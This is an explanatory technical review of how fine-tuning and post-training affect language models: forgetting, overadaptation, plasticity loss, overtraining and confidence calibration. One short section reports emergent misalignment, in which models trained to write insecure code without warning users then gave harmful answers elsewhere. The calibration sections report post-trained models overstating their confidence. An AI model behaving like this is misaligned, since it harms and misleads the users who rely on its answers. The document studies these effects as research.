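The general text can come from the model itself instead of the original training data. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) let a model generate text before fine-tuning, then penalised changes in its predictions on that text. This almost eliminated forgetting when a small Llama model learned Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. It also allowed higher learning rates, which save computing time because halving a low learning rate roughly doubles the number of steps needed.

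A model may still forget if it has no spare capacity. Marek and colleagues taught Spanish to language models with 6 million parameters. A model pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter could improve its Spanish without losing English, but one pretrained on 17,000 tokens per parameter could not, even with the penalty.

When the fine-tuning data are narrow, the loss doesn't penalize changes to the model's other outputs, and the learning rate strongly affects how much those outputs change. Lowering the learning rate is easier than broadening the data and often prevents most of the damage, but broader data can protect abilities that a low learning rate alone doesn't.

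### Too much adaptation for the task itself

Too much fine-tuning can also hurt performance on the fine-tuning task itself. Hao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Overadaptation in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found that combining a language model with its fine-tuned version preserved general knowledge and outperformed the fine-tuned model on the fine-tuning task. They call the problem overadaptation and explain it as a trade-off between bias, the error from adapting too little, and variance, the error from fitting chance features of a small dataset.

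Suppose the original model's prediction has a squared bias of 4 and no variance, while the fine-tuned model's prediction has no bias and a variance of 2. Giving the fine-tuned model a weight of α leads to an expected squared error of

$$4(1-\alpha)^2 + 2\alpha^2$$

This is 4 for the original model, 2 for the fine-tuned one and 1.33 at the best mixture, α = 2/3.

The benefit of averaging the old and new weights depends on how much of the change from fine-tuning was unnecessary. In Lin and colleagues' medical experiment, averaging lowered medical accuracy from 53.4% to 19.8% at the lower learning rate and from 55.8% to 40.1% at the higher one. The medical task seems to have required most of that change.

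Overadaptation also appears when the task stays the same but its subject matter changes. In *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models*, Fesser, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to explain how a genetic variant leads to a disease through a network of interacting molecules, then tested the models on familiar networks and on networks missing from the training data. A 1.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on familiar networks rose from about 68% after one pass through the data to 90% after 16. Its accuracy on unfamiliar networks peaked at about 73% after two to four passes, then fell to 68% after 32.

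Accuracy fell here, though by only about 5 points. By contrast, the image classifiers that Andreassen and colleagues studied kept gaining accuracy on shifted data and lost only their advantage over ordinary models.

Repeating the same data seems to do more harm than adding new data. In a separate task on protein function, Fesser and colleagues trained for a single pass and increased the number of examples from 4,000 to 20,000. The 1.7-billion-parameter model's score on unfamiliar species rose from 0.11 to 0.22 and did not fall later. Reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning also raised accuracy on unfamiliar molecular networks by about 5 points.

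### Emergent misalignment

Narrow training can also change a model's behaviour broadly without removing a skill. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that models fine-tuned to write insecure code without warning the user also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. Awasthi and colleagues cite a related experiment in which a model fine-tuned to use archaic bird names adopted a broader nineteenth-century persona, even on questions unrelated to birds.

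Awasthi and colleagues suggest that gradient overlap may explain such results. If a model uses some of the same weights for old bird names and for nineteenth-century writing in general, training on the names will also affect the writing. But their theorem gives only a minimum size for the off-target change. It doesn't predict what form the change will take, so it doesn't explain why the new answers resemble those of a consistent character instead of a random mix of errors. They also didn't test the theorem on language models.

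## How training can reduce a model's ability to learn new tasks

A model's plasticity is its ability to learn a new task from further training. Researchers measure it by training a copy of the model on the new task for a fixed number of steps and testing how well the copy does. To see whether some other training affects plasticity, they run this test on the model before and after that training. If the later copy does worse, the training has reduced the model's plasticity.

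A model can have any one of three problems without the others: loss of plasticity, forgetting, and poor accuracy under shift. Suppose a company fine-tunes a language model on American legal questions. The table shows four possible results, in per cent.

| Result | Programming, an old skill | Legal questions from other countries | Chemistry, after 1,000 new training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No problem | 60 | 75 | 70 |
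| Forgetting | 30 | 75 | 70 |
| Poor accuracy under shift | 60 | 40 | 70 |
| Lost plasticity | 60 | 75 | 45 |

Some researchers report the gain from the extra training instead of the final score, but this can mislead. A model that improves from 5% to 17% gains more than one that improves from 10% to 18%, but its final score is lower.

To test whether training reduces plasticity, researchers either fine-tune a model on one task and then on another, or vary the length or settings of pretraining and then fine-tune once.

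### Fine-tuning on one task after another

The most dramatic loss of the ability to learn new tasks appeared in *Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, 2026), which compared ordinary reinforcement learning with "fast-slow training". Fast-slow training alternates between updating the model's weights (slow) and improving its prompt (fast). Every six steps, a second language model reads some of the model's answers and the feedback on them, then proposes better prompts. Because the prompt can hold task-specific advice, the weights don't need to change as much.

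Tiwari and colleagues first trained models on maths or physics with each method. They then trained every model for 400 steps with ordinary reinforcement learning on HoVer-hard, a task in which the model writes a search query to find the Wikipedia articles needed to check a claim. For comparison, they gave the same HoVer-hard training to a base model that had skipped the first stage.

After ordinary reinforcement learning on maths, accuracy on HoVer-hard fell to about 0% within 40 steps and stayed there. After fast-slow training on maths, the model learned the task about as well as the base model did. The difference was much smaller after training on physics, with final accuracies of 19.9% for ordinary reinforcement learning and 24.2% for fast-slow training.

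The physics result may not show any loss of plasticity. In a separate experiment, Tiwari and colleagues trained the standard Qwen3-8B model directly on HoVer-hard with ordinary reinforcement learning, and its accuracy peaked at 19.7%. The two runs were not matched, but the similar scores suggest that learning physics first did little harm to the model's ability to learn HoVer-hard.

The maths result is also hard to generalise. The standard model was already too good at maths to improve much, so Tiwari and colleagues used a version they had fine-tuned themselves, which followed instructions less well than the standard model. The collapse may therefore depend on the starting model as well as the maths training.

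A score near 0% is also only slightly below where an untrained model starts, since the standard Qwen3-8B scores about 2.5% on HoVer-hard. At such low scores, reinforcement learning has little to work with, since a problem gives no training signal when all eight of the model's answers to it are wrong. If each answer has a 2.5% chance of success, at least one of the eight succeeds on

$$1 - 0.975^8 \approx 18\%$$

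of problems. If the chance falls to 0.1%, this share falls to 0.8%. A model whose accuracy has dropped to almost nothing could stay there even if its weights could still learn. Training it on examples of good search queries would show whether they can.

Tiwari and colleagues also trained models on three tasks in a row, with 200 steps for each. The tasks were checking facts, predicting the output of computer programs, and physics. Ordinary reinforcement learning stalled on the second one:

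| Method | Final accuracy on program outputs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 20.4% |
| With 20% of examples from earlier tasks | 19.1% |
| With a penalty on KL divergence from the base model | 20.2% |
| With a prompt optimised once at the start of each task | 34.2% |
| Fast-slow training | 40.6% |

Accuracy on checking facts stayed between 44% and 46% with every method, so forgetting can't explain the stall. Penalising movement away from the base model didn't help at the one strength tested. A better prompt made up most of the difference, but not all of that improvement came from learning. In another experiment, an optimised prompt raised the untrained model's accuracy on this task from 22.8% to 30.2% without changing its weights.

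The stall on program outputs happened again when training began with physics and ended with fact-checking. But ordinary reinforcement learning did better on fact-checking than fast-slow training, scoring 49.0% against 45.6%. In a longer series of six simpler tasks, models trained with either method learned all six. A model can therefore learn a task very poorly after reinforcement learning on another, but this often doesn't happen.

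### Too many passes through the fine-tuning data

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested aggressive fine-tuning more directly by varying how long it lasted. In *When RL Fails after SFT*, they fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on worked maths solutions for either 2 or 32 passes through the data, with the same learning rate. They then gave both versions the same reinforcement learning on maths. The scores below are percentages, averaged over tests of maths and of other subjects.

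| Supervised fine-tuning | Before reinforcement learning | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 passes | 9.1 | 17.0 | 7.9 |
| 32 passes | 10.0 | 14.9 | 4.9 |
| 32 passes, then partly undone | 5.4 | 17.5 | 12.1 |

The model with 32 passes scored higher than the other model before reinforcement learning but lower after it, so a developer who chose by the earlier scores would have picked the model that ended up worse.

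Liu and colleagues found that the extra passes made the model's choice of each next token much less varied. The average entropy of its token probabilities, which is zero when the model always picks the same token, was 0.184 after 2 passes and 0.024 after 32. Like a very low success rate, this could leave reinforcement learning with little to learn from, because the eight answers it compares would be nearly identical.

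The damage was largely reversible. Averaging the overtrained and original weights equally was enough to raise the final score from 14.9 to 17.0. The version in the last row of the table also restored the original values of the few units that contributed most to the overconfident predictions.

Thirty-two passes is an extreme amount. The effect was weaker in a second experiment, in which a larger model learned to handle customer-service requests with software tools. After reinforcement learning, the overtrained version scored 70.3% on retail requests, compared with 78.3% for the moderately trained one, but it did better on airline requests, scoring 19.9% compared with 16.1%.

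Many passes through the same data don't always make new tasks much harder to learn. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026) used supervised fine-tuning to train a model with 0.5 billion parameters on maths, programming and general questions in turn, with 20 passes through each dataset. Later tasks became only slightly harder to learn. Reinforcement learning may do more harm because the model has to find the right answers itself, whereas supervised fine-tuning provides them. But the studies also used different models and tasks, so this explanation needs a direct test.

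### Longer pretraining, worse fine-tuning

Long pretraining can also make a model worse after fine-tuning. The main evidence in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) comes from OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters whose developers released versions saved throughout pretraining. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned these versions to follow instructions, choosing the best learning rate for each.

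Springer and colleagues found that more pretraining can make a model perform worse after fine-tuning, which they call catastrophic overtraining. More pretraining always helped before fine-tuning. But once fine-tuned, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored over 2% worse on several standard tests than the version stopped at 2.3 trillion, and up to 3% worse on a test of following instructions. It performed about as well as a version pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens.

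The term covers both the loss of existing abilities and the loss of plasticity, the ability to learn new tasks. The standard tests measure general knowledge and reasoning, so lower scores on them mean the model lost more of what it already had. Only the lower score on following instructions suggests lost plasticity, because that was the new task. When Springer and colleagues instead taught the model to answer questions about images, it kept getting better at the new task with more pretraining, but some of its older abilities suffered.

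They attribute the damage to progressive sensitivity, where the same size of change to the weights does more harm after longer pretraining. They tested this by pretraining small models on 4 to 128 billion tokens and adding random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise raised perplexity on web text more in models pretrained on more tokens.

For a small change of size δ near a minimum of the loss, the damage is roughly

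$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,h\,\delta^2$$

where h is the sharpness, or how steeply the loss curves upwards around the current weights. If longer pretraining raises h from 2 to 8, a change of 0.1 does damage of 0.04 instead of 0.01. Halving the change brings the damage back to 0.01, but the smaller change may not be enough to learn the new task.

This is why a lower learning rate doesn't always solve the problem. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 30 million parameters on six datasets, choosing the learning rate that worked best for each new task. As pretraining continued, perplexity on web text after fine-tuning eventually got worse for four of the datasets, while performance on the new task got worse for only two.

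### What the linear model explains

Springer and colleagues also prove that progressive sensitivity occurs in a simple network with two linear layers, d inputs and d outputs. Its task consists of separate features with strengths σ₁ > σ₂ > … > σ_d. Starting from small weights, gradient descent learns the features one at a time, strongest first. Each feature the network hasn't learned yet adds the square of its strength to the loss.

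A learned feature of strength σ is the product of two weights, one in each layer and each of size √σ. The weight in one layer multiplies any noise in the other, so every new feature gives noise another way to do damage. If the noise on each weight has variance γ², learning the nth feature changes the expected loss after noise by

$$2d\gamma^2\sigma_n - \sigma_n^2$$

The first term is the extra damage from learning the feature, and the second is the benefit. If 2dγ² is 0.5, learning a feature of strength 1 changes the loss by 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, which is an improvement. But learning one of strength 0.4 changes it by 0.2 − 0.16 = +0.04, so the noisy network would have a lower loss without that feature. Since the network learns weaker features later, pretraining eventually reaches a point after which continuing it increases the noisy network's loss.

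Suppose the new task uses the same features as pretraining but at different strengths, and one feature has strength 1 in pretraining and 3 in the new task. If pretraining stops before the network learns this feature, both of its weights are zero, so its gradient is zero and fine-tuning can't learn it either. The missing feature adds 1² = 1 to the pretraining loss. If pretraining does learn the feature, fine-tuning moves its strength from 1 to 3, which adds (3 − 1)² = 4 to the pretraining loss.

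A penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights can reduce this damage. If the penalty stops the feature at 2, the pretraining loss rises by only 1, but the loss on the new task is also 1 higher.

However, longer pretraining makes this network better at the new task. Without the feature, the loss on the new task would include a term of 3² = 9, which falls to zero when the feature is fully adjusted. The linear model therefore explains why longer pretraining can lead to more forgetting, but not why OLMo-1B became worse at following instructions. Rofin and colleagues describe heavily pretrained models as more plastic, because they learn new features and lose old ones more readily.

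### Replications and other explanations

Later work supports the main observation, but the number of tokens may not be the only cause. Rofin and colleagues found that fine-tuning with a high learning rate caused more forgetting in later versions of several models. They attribute this to how developers lower the learning rate during pretraining.

Suppose the loss is ½hx², where x is a weight's distance from its best value. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes x to (1 − ηh)x, so x shrinks only if

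$$h < \frac{2}{\eta}$$

With a learning rate of 0.1, training can settle only where the sharpness is below 20, but with a rate of 0.01 it can settle where the sharpness is as high as 200. Lowering the rate therefore lets a model move into sharper regions, where later changes do more damage.

SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, fits this explanation well. Its developers kept the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and lowered it near the end. Sharpness and forgetting both stayed fairly steady until the rate fell, then rose suddenly. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this correlation doesn't prove that the lower rate caused the forgetting.

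The OLMo-1B result doesn't show whether more tokens or a lower learning rate was responsible, because later versions had both. In the experiments with small models, Springer and colleagues lowered the learning rate to zero over each run, and longer pretraining still increased sensitivity. But the longer runs also had more steps at low rates, so the learning rate could still have contributed.

The harm from long pretraining also depends on how the model switches to the new data. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) revisits OLMo-1B and compares an abrupt switch with two gentler methods. One moves gradually from the pretraining loss to the fine-tuning loss, and the other mixes in pretraining examples throughout. Both reduced the harm while keeping strong performance on the new task.

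*The Butterfly Effect* (2025) gives related evidence by measuring whether small disturbances early in fine-tuning lead to very different final weights. Longer pretraining made small image models less sensitive to these disturbances, but it could make OLMo more sensitive when the new task was maths.

Springer and colleagues also found the clearest exception to overtraining. In the same tests, OLMo-7B showed no such decline when trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. Larger models may avoid the problem, or it may start later in them.

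### Does a larger model keep its plasticity?

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, measured how long language models of different sizes can train before they start to lose plasticity. They pretrained eight models, with 5 million to 314 million parameters (not counting token embeddings), on eight languages in turn. They trained each model on 5 billion tokens of one language before moving to the next, and repeated the full cycle up to 48 times.

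After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, which was not one of the eight languages, then discarded the copy. They measured learning by the area under the curve of the copy's loss, which is smaller when the loss falls sooner or further. The change since the first cycle, in per cent, is

$$100\left(\frac{\mathrm{AUC}_k}{\mathrm{AUC}_1} - 1\right)$$

where AUC_k is the area after cycle k. Most of the models first became better at learning Vietnamese, probably because knowing other languages helped. The improvement reached about 0.5% for the model with 53 million parameters and more than 1.5% for the largest. Eventually all eight models became worse at it again, and the smaller ones did so sooner.

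Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues fitted a formula to the point at which each model's learning was at its best:

$$T = 1.3\times10^{-5}\,P^{0.8269}$$

Here P is the number of parameters and T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks of training before the decline begins. Because the exponent is below 1, doubling P multiplies T by only about 1.77. A larger model therefore loses plasticity later, but size alone doesn't prevent the loss.

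For a model with 1 billion parameters, the formula gives 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens. For a model with 7 billion, it gives about 9 trillion tokens. This roughly agrees with the results of Springer and colleagues, who saw harm in OLMo-1B beyond about 2.5 trillion tokens and none in OLMo-7B up to 3 trillion. But the agreement is weak evidence for the formula, because a 7-billion-parameter model is more than 20 times the size of any in the study behind the formula, the formula fits two of the eight models poorly, and learning Vietnamese is a different test from following instructions.

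The formula also gives the point at which learning stops improving, which can come long before the model is worse than it was at the start. For the model with 27 million parameters, the formula gives about 90 billion tokens. It took about 320 billion tokens for the model to become slower at learning Vietnamese than it was after the first cycle.

The three smallest models also lost plasticity when they trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages, so switching languages abruptly wasn't the only cause. The 27-million-parameter model, however, took until about 475 billion tokens to fall below its starting point. A falling learning rate wasn't necessary either, since the rate stayed constant after a short warm-up for each language.

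Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues examined the networks' internals but found no cause of plasticity loss that fitted every model. In one layer of the 53-million-parameter model, more than 95% of the units became dormant, meaning that their average activation was at most 1% of the layer's average. But in the 12-million-parameter model, dormant units didn't become more common after the fifth cycle, even though its ability to learn kept declining. Large weights didn't explain the decline in every model either, because the average size of the weights in the 106-million-parameter model fell between the eighth and twentieth cycles while plasticity declined.

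### A worse base model that learns better

Developers usually choose pretraining settings that give the lowest loss at the end of pretraining, but these aren't always the best settings for later fine-tuning. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, varied weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta'_t - \eta\lambda\theta_t$$

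Here θ′_t is the weight after the usual gradient update, η is the learning rate and λ is the decay strength. With η = 0.001 and the common default of λ = 0.1, the decay removes 0.01% of the weight at each step.

Researchers pretrained three one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 models on 140 tokens per parameter, each with a different strength of weight decay. The model with the default decay of 0.1 had the lowest loss on held-out pretraining text, at 2.609, compared with 2.621 for 0.3 and 2.706 for 1.0. But after fine-tuning on six kinds of reasoning task, both of the other models did noticeably better on average than the default one, and the model with a decay of 0.3 did best.

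Pretraining loss and fine-tuning results conflicted less when Han and colleagues used only 20 tokens per parameter. A weight decay above 0.1 improved both the base model and the results of fine-tuning, although in three of the four models the best value was higher for fine-tuning than for pretraining loss. Stronger decay also remained better when they varied the learning rate and other settings.

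Stronger weight decay made it easier to read information such as a text's topic from the model's activations with a linear probe. It also simplified the matrices that control attention and narrowed the gap between the loss on training text and the loss on new text. Any of these changes might help later learning, but Han and colleagues did not test the effect of each one separately.

The largest model Han and colleagues trained had 4 billion parameters, and their maximum of 140 tokens per parameter was far below the roughly 3,000 that OLMo-1B received. They warn that a lower pretraining loss may matter more than the extra plasticity in very large or heavily pretrained models. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.1 for all their models, so it is unknown whether a higher value would delay the loss of plasticity they measured.

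## What post-training does to a language model's confidence

Pretraining often leaves a language model with well-calibrated token probabilities, and post-training usually makes them less reliable. Post-training turns a pretrained ("base") model into a chatbot, typically by combining supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning that rewards answers that people prefer or that a program verifies as correct. How much calibration worsens depends partly on what counts as the model's confidence.

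### Three readings of confidence

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, distinguish three measures. Token-based confidence comes from the model's probabilities. One version multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer y to a question q:

$$\mathrm{Conf}(y) = \prod_{i} \pi(y_i \mid q, y_{<i})$$

Consistency-based confidence is the agreement among several answers to the same question. Verbalised confidence is a figure the model writes, such as "90%".

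A model's token-based confidence, the share of its answers that agree in meaning, and the confidence it states in words can differ widely for the same question. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and writes "Canberra" 40% of the time, "It's Canberra" 30%, "The capital is Canberra" 15% and "Sydney" 15%. The most probable wording has a token-based confidence of 40%, but 85% of the answers name Canberra. The model might also write that it is 99% sure.

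Token-based confidence also falls as answers get longer. If an answer has 100 tokens, each with a probability of 99%, the whole answer has a probability of only about 37%, even if every other likely answer means the same thing. Many researchers avoid this problem by using multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter.

### What each kind of training rewards

Cross-entropy loss is lowest when a model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training text, and some of the errors it penalises are easy to fix. Suppose a model gives "Canberra" 80% and "Sydney" 20% in passages that actually continue with "Canberra" 70% of the time and "Sydney" 30%. Its average loss on those passages is 0.639. Matching the actual percentages reduces the loss to 0.611, and the model doesn't have to learn any geography to do it. But matching the text doesn't make the model accurate about the world.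 If 70% of similar passages repeated a misconception, the model would learn to give the misconception a probability of 70%.

Nakkiran and colleagues (2025) extend this kind of argument from tokens to meanings in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They argue that a base model's answers, grouped by meaning, should be calibrated if the model can predict, before it starts writing, how its answers will be distributed over those meanings. A model can plausibly do this for a short factual question, but much less plausibly when the answer depends on a long calculation it has yet to write out.

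A reward for correct answers works differently. Suppose there are two possible answers, and that everything the model knows makes the first one 60% likely to be right. If the model gives the first answer with probability p, its expected reward is

$$0.6\,p + 0.4\,(1-p) = 0.4 + 0.2\,p$$

If an answer is right 60% of the time, the expected reward is 0.52 when the model gives it a calibrated probability of p = 0.6, and 0.60 when p = 1. The reward therefore pushes the model towards 100% confidence in that answer, whereas cross-entropy loss would be lowest at p = 0.6.

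A model that splits its probability between two correct responses earns the same reward as one that puts it all on a single correct response, although the reward does not favor keeping both. Ma and colleagues therefore overstate the case when they claim that the best solution always puts all the probability on one correct response.

Verbalised confidence, the percentage a model states for its answer, doesn't affect the reward if the reward depends only on the answer. Human preferences may push it upwards. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) cites earlier work which found that reward models, the networks that stand in for human raters, often score confident answers higher whether or not they are right.

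### Calibration before and after post-training

According to OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023), the base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and became less so after post-training. Chatbots also receive questions in a different format from base models, which could explain part of the change. To separate the effect of format from that of post-training, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested the base and post-trained versions of six open models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.

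Post-training increased calibration error more than the chat format did. With the same plain prompt, post-training raised the average ECE from 0.062 to 0.193, and adding the chat format raised it further to 0.220. Accuracy also improved, by 3.7 points with post-training and another 1.1 with the chat format. The effect on calibration varied widely between models. ECE rose from 0.057 to 0.109 for the largest Llama model and from 0.062 to 0.421 for the smallest Gemma model.

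The table shows the average ECE over the six models for three ways of reading confidence.

| Reading of confidence | Base model | Post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's letter | 0.062 | 0.220 |
| Probability of "true" when asked if an answer is correct | 0.096 | 0.288 |
| Stated percentage | 0.393 | 0.608 |

The base models' stated percentages were already poorly calibrated, so the usual claim that base models are well calibrated applies only to their token probabilities. The test was also unusually hard on stated percentages because it asked about all four options for each question, and only one is correct. A model that called every option 80% likely would be right 25% of the time, giving it an ECE of 0.55.

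Models' stated confidence percentages do better when judged only on the answers the models choose. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) compared these percentages with token probabilities for GPT-4o and two Llama models. The two measures had similar calibration errors, and the stated percentages were often slightly better. However, most of these models' answers followed written reasoning, and once a model has written "the answer should be C", the token probability of C is close to 100% even if the reasoning is poor.

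Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that post-trained models are more confident in answers that appear to be their own. They placed the same answer in either the model's turn or the user's, then asked the model how likely it was to be correct. Stated percentages averaged 18 points higher when the answer appeared to come from the model, and confidence expressed in words such as "high" or "very low" was 27 points higher on a 100-point scale. For the largest Llama model, the difference in stated percentages was only 1.5 points.

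Presenting the model's answer as the user's therefore reduces overconfidence without retraining. But the experiment inserted all four options into the model's side of the conversation, including ones it would never have chosen. With so many wrong answers, almost anything that lowers an overconfident model's confidence will improve its ECE, so the benefit could be smaller for answers the model gave itself.

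### Rewards for verifiable answers

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers can raise a model's confidence even where it is already too high. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems with a reward for correct answers, then tested it on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school competition. The model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. A version of ECE that counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

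The existing models tested were already poorly calibrated, all with an ECE above 0.3 on problems from another competition, the AMC. They differ in too many ways for this result to show how much of their overconfidence came from reinforcement learning.

The damage can be much greater on unfamiliar subjects. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on maths, rewarding it only for correct answers. The ECE of its stated confidence barely changed on new maths problems, going from 0.208 to 0.211. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it rose from 0.419 to 0.609, even though accuracy improved from 35.7% to 38.6%. After training, the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.50 on both tests. In a 30-billion-parameter model, ECE also rose more on GPQA, from 0.248 to 0.400, than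 on maths, from 0.137 to 0.162.

One way to reduce overconfidence is to reward accurate confidence as well as correct answers. Ma and colleagues found that earlier methods of this kind improved calibration but lowered accuracy. They think the two goals conflict because making correct answers more likely tends to raise the model's confidence, while correcting overconfidence requires lowering it. Their proof treats the model's accuracy as a fixed target, although higher accuracy would also narrow the gap between confidence and accuracy.

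Their own method applies the correctness reward only to the tokens of the reasoning and answer, and the calibration reward only to the tokens that state the confidence. Across five maths tests, it lowered the ECE of Qwen3-8B from 0.435 to 0.128, and the model was about as accurate as when trained for correctness alone.

### Training a model to predict its own accuracy

Better calibration after such training doesn't show what the model has learned. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) investigated this in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, using ten small open models and multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic. For each question, they recorded the probability that the original model gave to the correct option. They then trained a modified copy of the model to predict that probability from the question and its options, before seeing any answer. Some topics, such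 as ophthalmology, appeared only in the test questions.

Before training, the confidence percentages that models stated had almost no correlation (0.04) with their accuracy on these questions. The trained predictions had an average correlation of 0.73. Part of the improvement could come from reading confidence directly from the network instead of asking for it in words.

Yax and colleagues then checked whether the predictions followed accuracy or something that usually goes with it. For a question with M options, they define the model's consistency as

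$$1 - \frac{H(p)}{\ln M}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_{j=1}^{M} p_j \ln p_j$$

where p_j is the probability the model gives to option j. Consistency is 1 if the model always picks the same option and 0 if all options are equally likely. If a model gives one of four options 97% and the others 1% each, its consistency is 0.88. It is 0.88 whether the favoured option is correct, so that accuracy is 97%, or wrong, so that accuracy is 1%.

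For Qwen3.5-9B, predictions on unseen medical topics had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. On unseen arithmetic problems, the correlations were 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy. Averaged over the ten models, the correlation with accuracy was 0.12 lower than the correlation with consistency on science and medicine, and 0.27 higher on arithmetic.

Yax and colleagues explain the difference by distance from the training data. The arithmetic test problems fell between easier and harder problems in the training set, while the medical and scientific topics were new. Models trained on arithmetic also switched to following consistency on questions about science or medicine. The further a question was from its 100 nearest training questions, the closer the prediction tended to be to consistency rather than accuracy, with a correlation of 0.49.

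Distance may be only part of the explanation. The size of the numbers can show how hard a sum is, but a medical question may have no such clue to its difficulty. The correlation of 0.49 also leaves about three-quarters of the variation unexplained.

The predictions were still informative about accuracy far from the training data, because a model that keeps giving the same answer is usually right. They failed when the model kept giving the same wrong answer. Qwen3.5-9B did this on many questions in the medical test, putting almost no probability on the correct option, but its predicted accuracy never fell below the 25% expected from guessing.

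Such errors are hard to detect from inside the model. If its training text contained a false claim as often as a true one, its answers can be equally concentrated for both. Asking again doesn't help, since the model will probably repeat the error. A prediction based on consistency alone will therefore be overconfident wherever such errors are more common than among the training questions.

On familiar topics, the model can learn from its past results that it is bad at a certain kind of question. Yax and colleagues compare this to what an outside observer could learn by watching the model. They found that this knowledge developed later in training than the ability to track consistency. It also largely disappeared when they read the prediction from the middle of the network instead of the end, while the ability to track consistency remained.

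*Also Small Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (2026) tested five models on three sets of questions that required increasingly specialised knowledge. Accuracy fell as the questions became more specialised, but a score for how well confidence ranked the answers stayed about the same. This is compatible with the results of Yax and colleagues, because confidence can still rank answers well when all the confidence figures are too high.

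### Do calibration gains transfer?

CALIBER, proposed by Finlay and colleagues, is among the more successful methods for improving calibration on unfamiliar subjects. The model outputs a confidence estimate twice, before it starts reasoning and after it has answered. The first estimate can depend only on the question, so its target is the fraction of the model's attempts at that question that are correct. The target for the second estimate is 1 if that particular answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. If three of eight attempts are correct, the first target is 0.375 for all eight, while the second is 1 for the three correct attempts and 0 for the other five.

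Training used 30,000 maths problems with numerical answers. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter model, based on the confidence it stated after answering. TriviaQA and SimpleQA are collections of factual questions.

| Test | Accuracy after | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| New maths problems | 78.0% | 0.208 → 0.028 | 0.644 → 0.806 |
| GPQA | 38.2% | 0.419 → 0.093 | 0.584 → 0.585 |
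| TriviaQA | 63.0% | 0.276 → 0.082 | 0.763 → 0.809 |
| SimpleQA | 5.0% | 0.720 → 0.296 | 0.592 → 0.669 |

ECE fell on every test, so some of what the model learned from maths transferred. On GPQA, however, AUROC did not improve. The model had learned to give lower confidence on these questions, but its confidence was no better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

The gains therefore don't contradict Yax and colleagues. Lowering confidence on a whole subject improves the average even if the model can't detect its consistent errors. The models of Yax and colleagues also made their predictions without any reasoning, while CALIBER's model could use its reasoning and answer when giving the second figure. These made only a small difference on the unfamiliar tests, where the second figure was on average 5.0 points higher than the first for correct answers and 3.6 points lower for wrong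 ones.

Matching each figure to its own target seems to matter most under shift. When Finlay and colleagues swapped the two targets, the smaller model's ECE on maths improved slightly, to 0.024. But on the three unfamiliar tests, both sizes of model had a lower ECE with the original targets. The largest relative difference was on GPQA, where the 30-billion-parameter model had an ECE of 0.025 with the original targets and 0.143 with the swapped ones.

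Calibration rewards can also leave a model's confidence much less sensitive to a test's difficulty than its accuracy is. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen3-8B with a reward for both correct answers and accurate confidence. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder maths test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

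Their explanation is that the model rarely tries low figures. Before reinforcement learning, fewer than 5% of its answers had a stated confidence below 0.5, and a model learns only from the figures it happens to write. If it chooses among possible figures with probabilities π_i and logits η_i, the gradient of the expected reward J is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

where u_i is the expected reward for stating figure i. If a model writes "30%" once in a thousand answers, the gradient for that figure is tiny even when 30% would be the best thing to write. In a batch of ten answers, there is only about a 1% chance that "30%" appears at all.

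Wang and colleagues therefore start with supervised fine-tuning on a wide range of confidence levels. The target confidence for each answer is halfway between the model's success rate on the question and 1 if the answer is right, or 0 if it is wrong. If the model solves a problem 30% of the time, the target is 65% for a right answer and 15% for a wrong one. Adding this stage improved calibration and discrimination with all five reinforcement-learning methods they tried, while accuracy stayed similar.

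### Difficulty without distribution shift

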